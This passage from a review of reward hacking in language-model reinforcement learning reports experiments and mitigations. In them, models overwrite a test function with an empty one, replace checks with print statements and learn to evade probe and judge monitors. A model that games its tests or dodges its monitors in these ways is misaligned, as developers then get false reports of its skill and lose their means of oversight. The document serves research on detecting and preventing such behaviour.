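The criterion for overfitting was lenient, however. A participant met it if any earlier reward beat the final one by a margin of four steps per episode with any of three standard algorithms, even if the final one was better with the other two. The 68% therefore shows that trial and error often discards a reward that would have worked better with another algorithm, but not that most of the final rewards were bad.

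Overfitting also affects comparisons between training methods. If researchers tune a reward until their own algorithm learns well and then test another algorithm on it, the other algorithm may perform worse only because nobody tuned the reward for it. Ablations have the same weakness, since removing a component may hurt performance only because the researchers chose the reward with that component in place.

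## What helps when the reward stays imperfect?

Designers rarely find every fault in a reward before training. Several methods therefore leave the faulty reward in place and limit how far a model exploits it. Researchers have tried many of these methods on nearly the same exploit, so the results are easier to compare than usual.

### An exploit that many groups have used

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Code that compiles earns 0.5 points, and code that also passes the tests earns 3 more. The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the code. If the model defines its own function with that name, its version replaces the real one, and an empty function counts as a pass, though the prompt doesn't point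 this out.

The model solved about 20% of the problems before training. Without a countermeasure, all ten training runs ended up producing more exploits than correct solutions. The researchers had released an earlier version of this environment in December 2025, along with a first benchmark of countermeasures.

The environment is useful for comparing methods because the real tests show exactly which outputs are exploits. But it has only one loophole, an obvious one, and the prompt names the function to overwrite. The model is also small and writes no reasoning before its code. A method that works here might still fail against several subtle loopholes at once.

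### Staying close to the original model

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the usual KL penalty on the same loophole. They trained Qwen3-4B under a system prompt describing an expert programmer, then measured its accuracy on the real tests and how often it hacked. The last column gives the hacking rate under a different prompt that forbids hacking.

| Training | Accuracy | Hacking | Hacking when forbidden |
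|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 38.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty under the default prompt only | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GRPO with a prompt that encourages hacking | 39.1% | 42.7% | 39.1% |

The ordinary KL penalty stopped the hacking but also prevented most of the improvement. The fourth row shows Zhao and colleagues' own method, which measures drift only on answers the model gives without the programmer prompt, so the model is freer to change when the prompt is present. It kept most of the accuracy gain, although its 3.5-point advantage over the ordinary penalty is smaller than the standard deviation between its own runs (3.8).

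Neither penalty removes the incentive to exploit. If a share q of the original model's outputs are exploits, the smallest possible penalty for a policy that always exploits is β ln(1/q), where β is the penalty's weight. With β = 0.05, as in these experiments, and one exploit in 10,000 outputs, this minimum is 0.46. If the exploit always passes and honest work passes 40% of the time, exploiting raises the average success reward by 0.6, which exceeds that minimum. GRPO's division by the standard deviation at least doubles the reward gain, but not the penalty. The penalty probably worked by keeping the model from finding the exploit and repeating it often enough to learn it.

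Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this reading. They fine-tuned the same model directly on examples of reward hacking, so it didn't have to discover the hacks itself. When they applied the penalty under the default prompt, the model still hacked in 74.2% of cases under the training prompt, but in only 10.7% under other prompts. Without the penalty, it hacked in about 69% of cases under both the training prompt and the others. The penalty largely confined the hacking to the training prompt but did not prevent it there.

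A weak penalty may do little even to stop a model from discovering an exploit. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) used a penalty weight of 0.001 in training two other small models that could rewrite their tests. One of them, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking 99.9% of the time.

These models write one response and stop, so a penalty on their outputs covers everything they do. Such a penalty may not be enough for an agent that runs hundreds of commands, just as it was not enough in the glucose simulation. Each command might look ordinary even as the agent gets closer to the scoring files. A penalty on the states the agent visits could catch this, but these coding experiments do not test one.

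Stopping training early also limits drift. In Wu and Tang's runs, the models tried from the start to rewrite the tests, but their own solutions failed the new tests. After about ten steps, they went back to trying to solve the problems. After about 25 steps, they began rewriting the tests again, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. Stopping at step 25 would have avoided most of the hacking, but the developer would have needed a measure other than the reward to know when to stop. Stopping then would also have ended training while the models still solved few problems.

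### Penalising what a monitor finds

A developer can subtract points when a monitor flags an exploit. Wong and colleagues tried two kinds of monitor, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a judge model. They set both to flag about 5% of clean outputs and made the penalty 3 points, equal to the reward for passing.

Most runs still learned to hack. After training with the judge, the model solved slightly more problems than before, but far fewer than a model trained without the loophole. After training with the probe, it solved slightly fewer than before.

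The failure depends on what kind of mistakes a monitor makes, as well as how many. Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors that had access to the right answer but returned the wrong one at random in 10% or 30% of cases. These did as well as or better than realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because a model can't learn to exploit random mistakes.

The rewards show how accurate such a monitor must be. If it is right with probability a, whatever the output, and honest work passes with probability s, then

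$$R_{\text{exploit}} = 3.5 - 3a, \qquad R_{\text{honest}} = 0.5 + 3s - 3(1-a)$$

and honest work earns more when a > 1 − s/2. With a 90% accurate monitor and the 35% success rate that Wong and colleagues saw when hacking usually took off, exploiting earns 0.8 and honest work 1.25. At the initial success rate of 20%, the two earn the same.

Easier problems should therefore reduce hacking, and they did. On a training set where the model initially solved 49% of problems instead of 20%, it learned to hack in 60% of the runs without a monitor, down from 100%. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on average. Wu and Tang found that Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking on easier problems, though Llama-3.2-3B did. They then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. Tighter limits made both models return to hacking sooner, which is good evidence that a shortage of rewards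 from correct solutions drives hacking.

In theory, a larger penalty can compensate for an inaccurate monitor. At a success rate of 35%, a monitor that is right 70% of the time would need a penalty about 1.6 times the reward for passing. In the experiments, heavier penalties suppressed hacking better, while light ones failed. But when Wong and colleagues doubled the weight and made the penalty proportional to the probe's or judge's score, 40% of runs degenerated, with the model producing only incorrect answers while changing its activations to lower the probe's score.

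Models learned to evade both monitors. Those trained against the judge more often added an explanation after the code (29% of exploits, up from 5%) or printed labelled test cases (21%, up from 5%). Each change correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes (about 0.03), so neither explains much of the failure by itself. The evasion also worked on judges not used in training. In three runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%. Checking a run with a second judge is therefore weaker protection than it seems.

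Models trained against the probe first found exploits that it already missed, and only later changed their activations so that the same text received a lower score. Dropping flagged outputs from training, instead of penalising them, prevented the second kind of evasion but not the first. When the judge flagged the outputs, dropping them worked no better than penalising them.

Wong and colleagues combined the changes that had helped and tried them in two new environments. They used easier problems and a more sensitive monitor, which was either a stronger judge or a probe that only dropped outputs. In a medical chat task, where a response earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, hacking fell by about 23 percentage points with either monitor, to the level of a model trained without the flaw. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge.

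In the other task, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing details. The improved judge cut hacking by 86 points, while the probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in its training data, but about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned.

Penalties worked better in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic-puzzle environment, where they brought hacking below 20% and preserved honest performance. For a 7-billion-parameter model, increasing the penalty also cut hacking on HumanEval, a separate set of programming tasks, from 38% to 15%. However, their methods needed access to the true reward or to information about which attempts were hacks, which the environment was built to supply.

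### Learning the reward

A designer can have a program infer the intended reward. Inverse reward design, proposed in the 2017 paper that described the robot and the lava, treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the environments they had in mind. If none of those environments contained lava, a designer who hated lava and one who didn't care would have written the same reward, so the robot should treat the harm from lava as unknown. If a shortcut across the lava saves 2 points, and the harm is equally likely to be 0 or 100 points, the shortcut loses 48 points on average and the robot should go around.

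The same caution could keep the robot off a harmless new carpet. The method also assumes that the written reward works well in the training environment. The vulnerability detector breaks this assumption because its reward favours the majority policy even on the training data. Inverse reward design could then infer that the designer wants the detector to always answer "no".

A reward can also be learned from people's preferences between pairs of responses. A reward model trained on such comparisons can be gamed like any other proxy, as Gao and colleagues' curves showed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that adding the discovered exploits to the model's training data did not prevent hacking in clinical counselling and creative writing. The model's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.48% before retraining and 78.61% after, so standard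 tests of a reward model would hardly have distinguished the two versions.

The paper's alternative keeps the reward model and adds penalties for unwanted habits. It discovers these habits and updates the penalties as the policy changes. This allowed longer training and produced better responses than training with the reward model alone. But it takes more compute, because a judge has to check every output for these habits. Each experiment also covered only one task.

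Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, apply it to a language model that has already trained on human preferences, to find out what that training rewarded. If π₀ is the model before training and π₁ the model after, and training maximised a reward with a KL penalty of weight β, then

$$R(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt } x$$

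A response that became four times as likely must have had a reward 1.39β higher than one whose probability stayed the same. To estimate the reward R, Beigi and colleagues train a network to pick out the later model's response from a set of responses by the earlier one. They then split the network's score into features, look for features that are unusually strong in known hacks, and retrain the policy with those features either unrewarded or penalized.

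The reported correlation between the reconstructed and actual rewards is at least 0.89, and the reported loss in the model's other abilities is no more than 3%. But a faithful reconstruction also reproduces the original reward's faults. Distinguishing these faults from legitimate preferences requires examples of hacking, so the method is better suited to removing a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, than to finding an unknown one.

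### Permitting the exploit during training

Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is allowed, prevented broader misalignment in experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues and by Jose and Stastny. Developers remove this instruction before deployment, hoping the model won't hack without permission.

The evidence that inoculation stops the hacking itself is weaker. Khalifa and colleagues found that it nearly eliminated hacking once they removed the instruction, but it lowered honest performance early in training, and that performance only partly recovered. They judged that penalties and cleaner initial training data preserved honest performance better. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the inoculated model still hacked 42.7% of the time under the programmer prompt and 23.3% of the time under the default prompt (standard deviation 17.4 points). Its accuracy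 was close to that of the untrained model.

The method may work partly because a model can tie what it learns to any fixed prompt used in training, whether or not that prompt gives permission. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) attributes some of the effect to this. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Across 120 fine-tuned models, behaviour learned under a prompt tended to spread less when the model's internal response to that prompt differed more from its response to the default prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

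If a model ties a behaviour to a prompt, similar prompts may trigger that behaviour again. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites work by Ward and colleagues in which statements phrased like the inoculation prompt triggered misalignment even when they meant the opposite. A user who wrote "do not exploit the tests" might get the behaviour they were trying to forbid.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a variant of inoculation prompting for supervised training. It pairs examples known to be clean with neutral prompts or prompts that reject the bad behaviour, and uses the inoculation prompt only for the remaining examples. This trains the model to behave well when the prompt doesn't permit bad behaviour, but the developer must be able to identify some clean examples with confidence.

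According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic's risk reports describe the use of inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Inoculation is a reasonable choice when the main worry is that hacking will spread to other misconduct.

### Changing the signal from inside the model

Wu and Tang looked for a way to detect hacking that did not depend on examples of hacked code. They wrote pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming, one describing a shortcut and the other an honest approach. They then averaged the differences between the model's activations on the two sentences in each pair to get a "shortcut direction". An output scores higher the further its activations point in that direction.

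Their best method multiplies the reward of any output whose score is above average by

$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)$$

where z is the number of standard deviations above the average, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and α is 2. An output just above average loses its whole reward. At one standard deviation above, a reward of 3.5 becomes about −1.6.

The table gives results for Phi-4-mini. Accuracy is on LeetCode problems with the loophole closed, and the hacking rate is with it open.

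| Training | Hacking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole open, no countermeasure | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Loophole open, shortcut direction removed while generating outputs | 72.3% | 6.1% |
| Loophole open, penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Loophole open, reward reduced by shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Loophole closed, no countermeasure | 2.5% | 15.2% |

The reduced reward also did best on Llama-3.2-3B, where hacking fell from 78.9% to 15.1%, and on two Qwen3 models, where it fell to between 16% and 18%. With the loophole closed, the reduced reward left Phi-4-mini's accuracy almost unchanged at 15.0%. It seems surprising that such a harsh rule doesn't harm honest training, since some honest outputs in a group will always score above average.

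A model might also learn to evade the score, as Wong and colleagues' models evaded their probe. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction barely changed during training, but they checked this in models trained without the countermeasure, where training put no pressure on them to evade the score. They would need to repeat the check on models trained against the score.

### Why repair should come first

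The strongest argument for fixing the environment is in the last row of the table, where closing the loophole led to less hacking and higher accuracy than any countermeasure used while it was open. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than their method. Wong and colleagues also say that monitoring does not replace careful design.

The difficulty is finding the loopholes. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks without showing them the verifiers' code. The models found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks. Some tasks had several different exploits, so stopping the search after the first repair could leave others open.

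Some faults are in environments that many developers share, so everyone who adopts the environment inherits them. *Avalon-M1* reports that SWE-rebench V2 included the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and that the MiMo coding environment left reference solutions on a branch inside the agent's workspace.

Developers who describe their practice combine repairs with measures taken during training. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on command-line agents, describes removing solutions from project histories, restricting network and file access, and excluding confirmed hacks from training. Its developers also write new blocking rules based on the hacks they find.

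Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* describes using a "hack agent" to search repeatedly for exploits before training, then running audits during training. When the grader cancels the reward for a confirmed hack, the advantages of the other outputs in the group change too. Suppose one of four outputs passes honestly, one passes by copying a leaked answer, and two fail. Cancelling the copied output's reward raises the honest output's advantage from +0.5 to +0.75 and lowers the copied output's from +0.5 to −0.25. Excluding the copied output instead would avoid reinforcing the copying but would not discourage it.

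The same grader ranks the remaining solutions by quality, because code can pass its tests without being good. In separate audits, Xiaomi found that models trained without this ranking increasingly hid errors, loosened validation checks and made changes specific to the evaluation. Models trained with the ranking tended to make smaller changes that stayed within the task. Xiaomi gives no counts for these audits, and models can also learn to exploit the grader.
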